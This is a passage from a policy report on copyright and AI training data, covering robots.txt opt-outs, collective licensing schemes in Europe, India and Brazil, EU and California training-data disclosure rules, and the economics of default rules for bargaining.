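Some companies already exclude restricted work from their training data. Fan and colleagues note that Apple respects robots.txt opt-outs when it collects text for its models, and that Google DeepMind excluded code with unsuitable licences when it trained AlphaCode, a system for writing programs. These examples show that developers can train models this way, but not how much the exclusions affect performance, because there are no matching models trained without them for comparison.

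Fan and colleagues recommend that developers respect opt-outs, and their evidence supports this reasonably well for general-purpose models. It also weakens the argument that opt-outs would severely hinder AI development. It is much less informative about what would happen if most large publishers in every field opted out.

### Who can still get the text

One objection to opt-outs is that they protect the companies that collected data first. OpenAI or Google may hold copies of pages that a start-up can no longer fetch. This advantage is smaller for older text, because anyone can download Common Crawl's archive, which goes back to 2008. Private crawls may contain more, but outsiders can't easily tell how much more.

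Companies that can pay for licences have a clearer advantage. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing deals. A start-up without a deal has to do without these papers' new articles. Given the results for news, this might do little harm to a general model, but it would hurt a chatbot that answers questions about current events. Opt-outs are a greater concern for a start-up building a medical assistant.

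Opt-outs also favour developers that ignore them. If one company respects robots.txt and another does not, the second gets more text without paying for it. The gain in general knowledge seems small, but the advantage is still a good reason for regulators to check compliance rather than trust companies to comply.

Researchers and archives lose access even when site owners don't mean to block them. An owner cannot use robots.txt to let Common Crawl share a page with historians but not with AI companies. *terms.txt* reports Longpre and colleagues' warning that publishers reacting to commercial training also block archives and research crawlers. Of the million most visited sites, 9.5% block Common Crawl's crawler completely, while 4.0% block Google's search crawler.

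European law does not prevent this. Research organisations may mine works despite an opt-out, but a linguist who relies on Common Crawl gets only the pages its crawler was allowed to fetch. To use the legal right in full, the linguist would need their own crawler, which a firewall might also block. A large technology company can afford to run a crawler much more easily than a university department can.

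A signal that refuses a particular use rather than a particular crawler, like Shoptet's, would restrict researchers less, because Common Crawl could still collect the page for them. Common Crawl also archives robots.txt files with their dates, so a developer can look up what a site refused when the crawler visited. The site's owner has to rely on every later user of the archive to check.

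## Collective licensing: designs, terms and uptake

A photographer who blocks AI crawlers may still be willing to license her work to AI companies, but no large developer will negotiate with her over a few hundred pictures. A collective management organisation can negotiate for her by licensing many owners' works together and dividing the money among them, as such organisations have long done for songs on the radio and photocopies in schools. Several of them launched AI licences in 2025 and 2026, but few developers are known to have bought one that covers training.

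### From a mandate to a payment

A collective licensing organisation first needs a mandate, the authority to license other people's work, which usually comes from a contract. A songwriter who joined a music society in 1995 probably let it license broadcasts and concerts under a contract that didn't mention AI training, so the society may have to change its terms or ask its members for new permission. Under the EU's 2014 directive on collective rights management, owners can choose which rights to hand over and can later take them back. A statute can also extend the organisation's authority to owners who never joined.

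The organisation then agrees terms with a developer. A licence may cover training, live retrieval or fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised collection. Some organisations also supply the works as clean files, which may be worth more to the developer than permission to use them.

Licence fees are harder to collect from AI developers than from radio stations, because a station pays for as long as it plays music, whereas a developer may copy a song once and earn money from the model for years. In Teosto's *Nordic Music CMOs Present Joint Principles for Licensing AI* (2025), five Nordic music societies propose licensing three stages: the training, the AI service and the use of its output. At each stage the developer could pay a fixed sum, a share of its revenue or both.

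Finally, the organisation divides the money. Suppose a developer pays €10 million for 2 million works. The organisation keeps 15% for its costs and splits the remaining €8.5 million equally, so each work earns €4.25. An illustrator with 300 pictures in the collection gets €1,275. A novelist with six books gets €25.50, less her publisher's share under the contract. The organisation would have to charge the developer about €235 million to pay €100 a work.

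An equal split costs little to run, but it pays the same for a snapshot as for a novel. The organisation could instead pay according to use. This is fairly easy for retrieval, because the system can log the pages it fetches. The Internet Licensing Collective, a non-profit body for publishers, pays this way. Deck (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* that its payments depend on how much content an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher. An article that the product consults to check a fact may earn less than one whose election results it displays. Training leaves no such record, so the organisation has to estimate each work's contribution or agree on a rougher measure, such as length.

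### Three designs

Collective licences differ in what happens to an owner who does nothing.

| Design | If the owner does nothing | Can the owner refuse? | Who sets the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The licence does not cover the work, and the owner gets nothing | Yes, by staying out | The organisation and the developer |
| Extended | The licence covers the work, and the owner can claim a share | Yes, by opting out | The organisation and the developer |
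| Statutory | The law permits the use, and the owner can claim a share | No | Usually a public body |

A work may still be used for training if its owner stays out of a voluntary licence. In the EU, a company may train on it under the text and data mining exception unless the owner has reserved their rights, and in Japan the company usually may even if the owner has objected. An extended licence covers more owners, but it also works only if developers have a reason to buy it. A statutory licence removes that problem by making payment compulsory.

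### Britain's licence without a known buyer

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) licenses copying from books, journals and magazines in the United Kingdom. It first promised a generative AI training licence for the third quarter of 2025, and later described it as an opt-in licence that would launch in 2026. Its general counsel, Serena Dederding, explained the reason for the licence in evidence to the UK Parliament, saying that direct deals tended to be between larger developers and larger publishers, and that a wide group of creators could not yet enter that market.

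*New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that publishers could begin to opt in that March. Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), which leads the project, would ask them to supply the content they wanted to include. CLA had built an online store where AI companies could pay to take this content for training or retrieval. According to CLA, the licence also covers fine-tuning, includes some indemnity and leaves publishers free to make their own deals.

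No developer is known to have signed a licence under the scheme. When it launched, CLA had only begun discussions with AI companies. In September, PLS's *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* (2026) still described collective licensing as "a possible route" and named no licensee.

Tom West, chief executive of PLS, told Press Gazette that the big developers would buy licences because publishers are closing off more of the web, lawsuits make licensing look safer, and developers need good human writing as poor AI text spreads online.

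The threat of lawsuits is the weakest of these reasons to buy a British licence, because a large developer can train in another country, and the suits it faces there mostly concern works outside the British collection. The content store is a stronger reason. West argues that developers would struggle to gather niche material from many separate owners, and a specialist publisher's archive may be behind a paywall that crawlers cannot lawfully bypass.

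CLA also sells a workplace licence that is easily mistaken for this one. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* (2025) explains that licences bought or renewed from 1 May 2025 let staff put published material into prompts. They do not cover training. Australia's Copyright Agency (2026) made a similar change to its business licence in May 2025, starting with news, but only began asking members about training licences in March 2026. It also mentions an AI Systems Training License from the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States.

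### Music licences in Sweden and Germany

Sweden's music society, STIM, announced its AI licence in September 2025 with Songfox as the licensee. Songfox is a Stockholm start-up whose users make songs with AI. Desmarais (2025), in *Swedish music rights group signs licensing agreement with AI company*, reports that STIM signed on behalf of its 100,000 artists. That figure is the whole membership, and developers may train only on music by members who have opted in. STIM treats the deal as a pilot.

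Any AI company that meets STIM's criteria can apply, but it must use independent attribution software, according to Music Business Worldwide. STIM's preferred supplier, Sureel, estimates which songs influenced each output, and STIM says this makes revenues auditable in real time. An auditor can check whether STIM's payments match the estimates, but checking the estimates is much harder because nobody knows the true influence of one song among thousands. The software may still be good enough for dividing revenue if members accept it, as they have long accepted samples and approximations for radio.

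Fees from one start-up will offset little of the income that music creators could lose to AI. CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, forecasts that AI could take up to 24% of their revenues by 2028 (CISAC, *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*).

Germany's GEMA published its own licence model in September 2024. GEMA asks for 30% of a provider's net income from generating music, with a minimum payment, and a further share when people use the resulting songs commercially. No developer is known to have signed the licence. GEMA has sued two unlicensed developers, OpenAI and the music generator Suno.

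The Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA against Suno in July 2026, in a case about six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), Suno must disclose information about its profits, and the ruling is not yet final. The ruling goes further than the OpenAI ruling because it covers copying for training in the United States. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges relied on German collecting society law to hear that part of the claim, and discussed American fair use over 30 pages. They found that Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions and so had no lawful access to the songs.

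If the ruling survives an appeal, developers of music AI could no longer count on avoiding GEMA's claims by training abroad. Rights holders gained nothing comparable from the British judgment in Getty's case, which may be one reason GEMA is suing while CLA is still looking for its first customer.

### Denmark's extended licence

The Nordic countries introduced extended licences in the early 1960s. Axhamn (2019) explains that public broadcasters used too much music to find every owner, and wanted legal certainty when they used songs by people who didn't belong to the societies they had agreements with. AI developers face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

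EU law has expressly allowed these licences since 2019, under Article 12 of the copyright directive. The organisation must represent enough owners in the field, treat non-members equally, publicise the scheme and let owners opt out easily at any time. A country may use such a licence only where asking each owner would be impractical. The licence can cover only uses in that country, so a Danish extended licence cannot authorise training in Sweden.

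Denmark approved the first extended collective licence for text and data mining and AI on 8 December 2025, for the organisation Tekst & Node. According to Foged (2026), in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*, the licence supplements existing school and workplace agreements. It covers literary works in AI tools for internal use, such as teaching in primary schools, administration in educational institutions and companies' own systems. A developer could not use it to train a chatbot for the public.

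Foged calls the result a "double opt-out". If a Danish poet does nothing, a company with lawful access may mine her poems under the exception without paying her. If the company's use falls outside the exception, the extended licence covers it, and she can claim a share of the fee. If she reserves her rights, the exception no longer applies but the licence still does, so the company has to pay for the mining too. To keep her poems out altogether, she must also opt out of the licence.

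An owner who wants to be paid must first reserve their rights. Danish organisations seem to understand this. The music society Koda and the publishers' association have advised members to reserve their rights, and the national broadcaster and a major newspaper group have reserved theirs. An individual poet is less likely to realise this is necessary. Australia's leaked collective licensing scheme would cover non-members in much the same way, but for training commercial AI models.

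### India and Brazil

India has proposed the clearest statutory licence. In December 2025 its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade released the first part of a working paper under the slogan "One Nation, One License, One Payment". The committee behind it had rejected exceptions that let developers train without paying, according to IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). Under the proposal, a developer could train on any work it had lawfully obtained, and the owner could not refuse. One central body would collect royalties at rates that a government-appointed committee would set. Developers would pay a share of their revenue once a model earned money, so start-ups would not face a large bill before they had customers.

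The central body would have to find and pay owners in a country with many languages and few established collecting societies outside music. A songwriter might get her share quickly, while a short-story writer in Assamese might wait a long time for an organisation that could recognise her work in a dataset.

Brazil's AI bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies, combines payment with a right to refuse. Commercial developers would have to pay owners for works used in mining, training or development. Owners could negotiate alone or collectively, and the payment should reflect the developer's size and the effect on competition. Owners could also prohibit the use, and a prohibition after training would not release the developer from liability for damage already done. Research bodies, libraries and museums could use works without paying under certain conditions.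 This makes the bill closer to a permission rule with guaranteed payment than to India's plan.

The best-known economic argument for a statutory licence comes from an analysis for the European Parliament (2025). The analysis uses a formal model to compare an exception, an exception with an opt-out, a licensing market and a statutory licence, and it favours the statutory licence. In the passage that PYMNTS quotes, it ranks the EU's current rule, an unpaid exception with an opt-out, lowest because opt-outs reduce the data available now and nobody funds future works.

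The ranking depends on how much data developers lose to opt-outs and whether payments lead people to create more. Fan and colleagues found little loss of general knowledge in small models trained without opted-out pages, which weakens the part of the case that rests on data loss. A payment of €4.25 is also too small to motivate anyone to write a novel. A statutory rate would have to be far higher than in the example, or favour scarce and valuable work, to increase future supply much.

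Some developers might accept compulsory payment. The French developer Mistral has called for a European content levy. A levy on every model sold in Europe would appeal to Mistral because its American competitors would also have to pay. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training*, published afterwards on 10 November 2026, proposes collective remuneration through copyright law and the rules on access to the EU market.

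### Licences announced and licences bought

| Licence or proposal | Main AI use | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CLA generative AI licence (UK) | Training, fine-tuning and retrieval | Publishers opting in, no known buyer |
| STIM (Sweden) | Training music models | Songfox, as a pilot |
| GEMA (Germany) | Generating music, and later use of the songs | No known buyer |
| Internet Licensing Collective | AI search | Yahoo |
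| Tekst & Node (Denmark) | Internal AI tools | Approved, no buyers named |
| India's blanket licence | Training | Proposal |
| Brazil's AI bill | Mining, training and development | No payment scheme operating |

Of these, only STIM has a named buyer for training, a small company called Songfox. No developer of a leading general-purpose model is known to have signed a collective training licence.

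*非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* (久遠, 2026) reports that the Internet Licensing Collective covers more than 3,000 media brands with one blanket licence. Yahoo, the only commercial licensee so far, has a deal for its answer tool, Yahoo Scout. The article also cites an estimate by the consultancy Mather Economics that collective licensing could be worth 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue and overtake American display advertising within three years. That forecast is highly speculative, given that the collective has only one commercial licensee.

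In January 2025, the Polish presidency of the Council of the EU sent European governments a questionnaire about collective management. According to MLex, they replied that collective licensing for AI training was uncommon, and most blamed developers' unwillingness to negotiate. Many of the replies drew on information from collective management organisations. The replies predate STIM's licence and Denmark's approval, but little that has happened since contradicts them.

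### When the buyer may already use the work

A collective management organisation has to be careful not to sell customers permission they don't need. In *Licensing works for AI* (September 2026), Viveca Still, a legal adviser at Finland's finance ministry, examines whether Nordic organisations comply with the collective management directive. She considers it clear that developers need permission to include protected material in an AI system's output, but not for uses plainly within a copyright exception. The organisations' licences nevertheless extend to uses within an exception.

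Under the directive, organisations must negotiate in good faith, and their prices must be reasonable in relation to the economic value of the use. In the €10 million example, suppose the owners of 600,000 of the 2 million works have never reserved their rights and the mining exception covers everything the developer does. The developer could fairly argue that it should pay only for the other 1.4 million. If every work is worth the same, the fee would fall to €7 million.

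The organisation can reply that the exception's exact scope is unclear. Viveca Still acknowledges that its application to generative AI remains uncertain, and some buyers will pay to avoid a lawsuit over it. That justifies a broad licence, but not charging full price for works the buyer could almost certainly use for free. The organisation could answer the complaint by listing reserved works and pricing them separately, though checking millions of reservations would add to its costs.

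Library and research groups make a similar complaint about paying twice. Wyber (2026), in *Apply AI?*, objects that using AI on material people can already lawfully read may require another licence or payment, or may breach a contract. The EU's research exception protects a university against this, but a company that subscribes to the same journal may have to pay for AI use on top of the subscription.

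### Meta Platforms Ireland and Streamz

Two cases at the Court of Justice, neither about AI training, limit how far a member state can go in arranging payment. *Meta Platforms Ireland*, decided on 12 May 2026, concerned Italian rules on fair compensation for press publishers. Advocate General Szpunar relied on it in his opinion of 19 November 2026 in *Streamz*, a challenge to a Belgian law that had similar rules for publishers and a separate payment right for authors and performers.

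According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), Szpunar thinks a state may supervise negotiations and make online services hand over the information publishers need to work out a price. But publishers must still be able to refuse permission or give it for free, and neither side can be forced to sign. He refers to the Meta judgment particularly on this last point.

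A dispute in Denmark illustrates this freedom. The Danish press collective, DPCMO, tried for years to negotiate with OpenAI, and in February 2025 the culture minister appointed a mediator. Rønde (2026), writing for the collective in *A united Danish media industry takes OpenAI to court*, says that OpenAI refused to take part, so the mediator stepped down and the publishers turned to the courts. A state can invite a developer to negotiate, and perhaps require it to provide its records, but if the same principle applies to training, the state cannot force the developer to buy a licence.

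One member state acting alone would thus have trouble copying India's plan, under which owners cannot refuse to have their work used for training. The EU legislature, however, could create a new exception for training and attach a payment to it. It already lets states do the same for private copying, so people may copy music at home and manufacturers of recording devices often pay a levy.

The other half of *Streamz* matters more to individual authors. If a singer transfers her rights to a record label and the label licenses a streaming service, the Belgian law still entitles her to payment from the service itself. She cannot sell or give up this right, and a collective management organisation exercises it for her. Subsidiaries of Google, Spotify, Meta, Sony Music, Universal and Warner are all challenging the law. Record companies that side with artists against AI developers may well oppose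 those artists when they seek payment of their own.

Szpunar accepts such a right in principle, with conditions. Authors and performers must be able to allow the use for free, the service must not pay twice for the same use, and the total must remain proportionate. The right must not prevent organisations from granting licences that cover several countries. For video and music-sharing platforms, the claim applies only to works they have permission to show, because the law requires them to block the rest.

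A legislature could give authors the same kind of claim against AI developers. It would have to decide how much of a fee already paid to a publisher counts as payment to the author. On Szpunar's reasoning, an author could probably use the claim against a licensed developer but would have to sue an unlicensed one. The judges have not ruled yet and may set different limits.

### Would authors see the money, and would developers get enough?

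Authors have reason to worry that licensing fees will reach their publishers but not them. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, reports the paper's argument that licensing under the EU's opt-out pays whoever holds the rights, often a publisher or label. A licensing organisation can reduce the problem by paying authors and publishers separately. The British scheme includes a society for authors and one for publishers, which should help, although how the fees are divided will matter more than who is represented. A payment right like Belgium's would give authors firmer protection.

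Others object that a collective licence treats consent as a question of price. An illustrator who objects to training a machine that competes with her does not want €4.25 a picture. Under a voluntary licence she can refuse, at least where the law requires permission. Under an extended one she can refuse only if she hears about it in time to opt out, and under a statutory one she cannot refuse. A statutory licence is easier to defend in countries such as Japan, where she could not have refused anyway, because she would gain a payment and lose nothing.

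Copyright owners seem only moderately hopeful about AI licences. The international federation of reproduction rights organisations, IFRRO, surveyed nearly 2,000 people for a study released in October 2026. *IFRRO Releases New Study on AI, Copyright Issues* (Albanese, 2026) reports that 96% thought current copyright law did not protect them adequately, but only a little over half thought AI licences would greatly improve their finances. IFRRO's members sell such licences, so its respondents are probably not unusually hostile to them.

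Developers' main objection is that no organisation can license the whole web to them. Biga argues that having to license every piece of content would be a major barrier. A blanket licence largely solves the paperwork problem, because one contract can cover millions of works, but it does not cover bloggers, forum users and others who belong to no organisation. Open Future likewise argues that even a licensing market that works well cannot cover most of the content that developers train on. This gap in coverage is the best argument for an extended or statutory licence.

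Developers may also fear a monopoly price. A society that represents nearly every songwriter in a country has strong bargaining power, and Queen Mary University of London's *ECL as a solution for training of AI* (2024) notes that Nordic societies have been accused of abusing it. In one of those cases, two Swedish television channels complained that STIM charged them a percentage of their revenue. The Court of Justice held in 2008 that a dominant society may do this if the charge broadly reflects how much music the broadcaster uses, unless a more precise method exists that would not cost disproportionately more. A developer that objects to GEMA's flat 30% could now argue that the attribution software in Sweden is such a method.

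## What developers must disclose about training data

An owner who has opted out, or who wants a share of a licence fee, needs to know whether a developer used her work, and usually only the developer can tell her. *Copyright and AI training data* (Buick, 2025) describes how developers have become more secretive. OpenAI named the main sources behind GPT-3 in 2020, but its paper on GPT-4 mentioned only publicly available and licensed data. The EU and California now require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but not a list of works.

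### The records each rule creates

Under an opt-in rule, a developer that obeys the law has a licence for everything it trains on. The developer and the rights holder each keep a copy of the licence, so a novelist can at least ask her publisher whether it licensed her book.

Under an opt-out rule, a developer needs a different kind of record to prove that it respected objections. The record has to show which pages it copied, when it copied them and what signals each site was using at the time. Some developers can evidently produce part of this. The Decoder's *Google uses publisher content to train AI despite opt-outs* reports that a Google DeepMind executive testified in court that the company had removed 80 billion tokens from DeepMind's training data because publishers objected, although Google's search division could still use the material. Google must have matched opt-outs to its data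 to calculate that total, but a publisher cannot tell from it what happened to its own pages.

A free-use rule requires neither record. Developers may still need to prove where they got their copies, since Singapore requires lawful access and American judges may consider whether the copies were pirated. But a Washington Post investigation from April 2024, cited by Buick, found that many AI companies kept no internal record of their training data for fear that it could become evidence against them.

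### The EU's template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Cullen International says the summary is meant to let owners check whether developers respected their opt-outs. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form developers must fill in. The form covers every stage of training and applies to open-source models too, but it does not require information about pages a chatbot retrieves while answering users.

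| Source | What the developer must state | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | A name and link for each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type | The names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed collections | Whether it has licences, and for which media | The names of the licensors |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, and a general description of the rest | Names that are not public |
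| Its own crawling | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and individual pages |
| Other sources, such as scanned books | A description | Titles |

The developer must also describe how it respects rights reservations and which opt-out formats it honours. It does not have to state on the form when it checked a site's signals or what it found.

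The list of domains is the most useful item for owners, but it leaves out most domains. A developer whose crawler took text from 20 million domains would have to name only 2 million, and a novelist's own website could easily be among the other 18 million. A small company has to list only 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is fewer. The Commission recommends that developers tell owners on request whether they used an unlisted site, but developers can refuse.

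The list also excludes sites whose pages the developer got from another party's public dataset, so a developer that names Common Crawl doesn't have to list the sites in it. A model could therefore be trained on a great deal of a newspaper's text without the newspaper appearing in the summary.

The Commission says it had to balance owners' interests against trade secrets, and that the Act requires only a summary. For the same reason, developers give the size of their data in three broad ranges, so a model trained on 11 trillion tokens and one trained on 100 trillion both fall under "more than 10 trillion tokens". Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for adopting the categories Open Future had proposed but requiring less detail.

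The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office checks whether a developer has filled in the form properly, not whether the developer used a particular book.

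### Looking for one novel in three summaries

A novelist may want to know whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trained on her book. Any of these companies could have found a pirated copy online, licensed the text from her publisher or scanned a printed copy.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names one public dataset, Common Crawl, and one crawler, GPTBot. The template asks for domain names, but OpenAI lists types of site, including "document-hosting and sharing services". People upload pirated books to such services, which might worry her, but the entry doesn't show whether her novel was used. When asked whether it has licences, OpenAI ticked "Other" instead of yes or no and explained that its partnerships may include access to private archives. She cannot tell from this whether her publisher is a partner.

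OpenAI gives the crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but it was founded in 2015 and announced its GPTBot crawler only in 2023, so for the first ten years no owner could have known to block it. OpenAI says it applies GPTBot signals to public datasets where they are available, which could cover some older pages, but it doesn't say whether it does the same for pages from its own earlier crawls.

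In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states, "A portion of the data corpus comes from acquired physical texts." The *Bartz* case showed that Anthropic bought and scanned print books for earlier models, so a novelist's book could be one of these texts, but the summary doesn't list the titles or give their number. Anthropic says it has licences for text and images but doesn't name the licensors. It describes domains only by type of site and by endings such as .com and .org, which exclude very few sites.

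Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Gemini 3 Pro and later models based on it. It names no datasets or domains. Google says the most relevant sites come from the "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". Novels therefore seem unlikely to be included, but Google doesn't rule them out. The Commission expects developers to publish the summary by the time a model reaches the EU market. Gemini 3 Pro reached it in November 2025, but Google's summary is dated 2 July 2026.

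The novelist therefore cannot find out from any of these summaries whether a company used her book. But she does learn the names of the crawlers GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which she can block from her own website before the next model is trained.

A summary can be more informative when the developer follows something like a permission rule. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that Bria AI's summary for its Bria 3.2 model describes training only on licensed data. An owner who has never licensed her work, directly or through an agency, can conclude without a list of titles that Bria should not have used it, though she has to trust Bria's statement.

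### Grades and the first official requests

Blankvoort and colleagues broke the template into 242 checks and graded the summaries they found. By January 2026 they had found only five, none of them from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. In the Phi-4 document, which may not have been meant as an official summary, Microsoft answered a question about public data by saying that it follows the relevant privacy laws.

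Developers published many more summaries around the start of enforcement. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the same research group, the AI Accountability Lab, listed 80 by early December 2026, along with 46 models that the lab thinks need a summary and don't have one. The lab grades the three summaries above at C or C+ for transparency and C or D+ for usefulness. Its highest grades go mostly to smaller developers and public projects.

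The grades depend partly on how the researchers weighted each question, and a model built from a few open datasets is easier to describe than Gemini. Still, if Apertus's developers can fill in the form properly, cost is a weak justification for Google not doing the same.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) found that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. Most of those that named Common Crawl did not say which of its dated versions they had used. Naming the version would be an easy improvement, because a site owner could look up her site in that version, and the developer would reveal little about how it builds a model.

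The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 AI companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. They included companies that had published no summary or had not answered informal questions. A company that doesn't reply can expect a second request and then risks a fine. The Office could achieve a lot by insisting on the domain names its template already requires.

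### California, Britain and the Transparency Index

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The requirement applies even though American developers may not need copyright owners' consent to train on their work, so an author could learn that a company used her work and still be unable to stop it.

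Britain has no such duty, only the government's March 2026 plan to develop best practice.

| | EU template | California's AB 2013 | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is disclosure compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Datasets | Names of large public ones | Sources or owners, in summary form | No set content |
| Crawled websites | Top 10% of domains | No separate list | No set content |
| Copyright and licences | Whether the developer has licences | Whether datasets contain copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them | No set content |
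| Measures to respect opt-outs | Yes | No | No set content |
| List of individual works | No | No | No |

California's act requires developers to disclose whether their training data includes copyrighted material. Almost any large dataset does, so a novelist learns very little from a truthful "yes". The act sets no penalty of its own.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law forces companies to give up trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

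*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, a January 2026 paper by Stanford researchers, compares such laws to nutrition labels. It argues that the laws often miss their aims because policymakers pay too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective. The novelist's search illustrates the problem, since a developer can fill in nearly every box without telling her what she wants to know.

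Voluntary disclosure has not done better. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores major developers on what they reveal about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. These scores predate the large developers' EU summaries.

A developer can also earn a point on the index even if owners can't trace their work. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google credit for naming its crawlers and explaining how to opt out, but publishers can't learn from that information what Google already has.

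### Presuming that the developer used the work

Some legislators want to shift some of the burden of proof from copyright owners to developers. Normally, an author who sues must show that the developer copied her book. Under a rebuttable presumption of use, she would only have to produce evidence that makes copying plausible. The developer would then lose on that point unless it showed that it had not used the book.

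Suppose a chatbot accurately describes a minor scene from chapter 14 that no review mentions. Under the normal rule, a court might find this insufficient to prove that the developer used the book. Under a bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025, the court would probably presume that the developer used it, because the owner could rely on any indication from a system's development, deployment or output that makes such use plausible. The developer could answer by searching its data and showing that the model had learned about the scene from a fan website.

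The Senate passed the bill in April 2026, but it also needed the National Assembly's approval to become law. In a March 2026 resolution, the European Parliament called for an EU-wide rebuttable presumption that would apply when developers fail to meet their transparency duties. It also called for developers to itemise the protected works they use. The resolution is not binding, and the Commission would have to propose legislation before either measure could take effect.

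Developers object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. When OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's training data, it cited competition and safety, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said more detail would make the model easier to replicate. Buick replies that protecting a company from imitation is only sometimes in the public interest, and that a model's weights are more sensitive than its sources. The objection is reasonable for the exact mix of data, which may have taken years to work out, but much weaker for naming public websites or letting a judge examine records in confidence.

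Cost is a stronger objection to Parliament's itemised list than to a presumption. Scraped text often has no reliable title or author, and Buick warns that identifying every work could drive out smaller developers. Searching for one book is far easier, as Fan and colleagues' search for New York Times passages suggests. Answering hundreds of claims could still be expensive for a start-up, and a developer that had deleted its data could not search it at all. But a presumption would at least give companies a reason to keep records, which many now seem to have reason to avoid.

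Buick's main argument is that transparency only helps owners enforce rights they already have, and the same is true of a presumption of use. A French novelist who had not opted out could prove that a company used her book and still lose, because the company could rely on the mining exception. A presumption of use also would not have solved Getty's main problem in London, which was showing that any training took place in Britain. In Japan, proof of use would seldom help an author, because training on her novel is usually lawful there.

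## How the default shifts bargaining power

Even if a novelist could prove exactly which companies had trained on her book, what she could charge them would depend on whether she had a right to refuse and how difficult or expensive it would be to use that right.

### A million works worth €2 each

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people would put a resource to the same use no matter who the law gave it to. The law would decide only who had to pay. By this argument, the same works would end up in a training dataset under either default. Under a permission rule, the developer would pay for every work that was worth more to it than exclusion was worth to the owner. Under a free-use rule, owners would pay the developer to leave out the rest.

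Bargaining over training data is expensive. Suppose a developer wants a million works, each worth €2 to it. A tenth of the owners value keeping their work out at €10, and the rest don't mind. Ideally the developer would use the 900,000 works whose owners don't mind and leave out the other 100,000, but finding an owner and agreeing terms costs €5.

Under a permission rule the developer makes no deals, because each would cost €5 and bring in material worth €2. The 900,000 owners who don't mind their work being used earn nothing, and the developer goes without their material, worth €1.8 million.

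Under an opt-out rule, the result depends on the cost of objecting. If an objection costs €1, the reluctant owners object and the developer uses the other 900,000 works without paying. If it costs €12, perhaps because owners have to track down copies on other people's websites, nobody objects and the developer uses everything. The developer gains €200,000 from the reluctant owners' works, but those owners lose €1 million, a net loss of €800,000 on that tenth of the works. In theory, a reluctant owner could pay the developer a little over €2 to leave her work out, but she would have to pay every other developer too, so the example excludes such payments.

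In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished between property rules and liability rules as ways for the law to protect an owner. A property rule lets her refuse, so anyone who wants the thing must agree a price with her. A liability rule gives her only a right to be paid, at a price that a court or public body sets. The permission rule is a property rule, and a statutory licence is a liability rule. An opt-out rule lets the developer use the work until the owner objects, and a property rule protects her from then on.

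If a public body set a statutory rate of €1 a work, the developer would use all million works and pay €1 million, which equals the reluctant owners' total loss from that use. Owners as a group would break even, but each willing owner would be €1 better off and each reluctant owner €9 worse off, because all owners would receive the same rate. Raising the rate above €2 would only stop the developer from using any of the works.

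A cheap collective licence makes the permission rule workable. Suppose an organisation spends 50 cents per owner to ask all one million for permission. If 900,000 agree and the developer pays €1 for each of their works, the owners share €400,000 after the organisation deducts its €500,000 in costs.

| Rule | Works used | Developer's gain | Owners' gain or loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission, no collective licence | 0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
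| Permission, collective licence at €1 | 900,000 | €900,000 | +€400,000 | €1.3 million |
| Opt-out costing €1 | 900,000 | €1.8 million | −€100,000 | €1.7 million |
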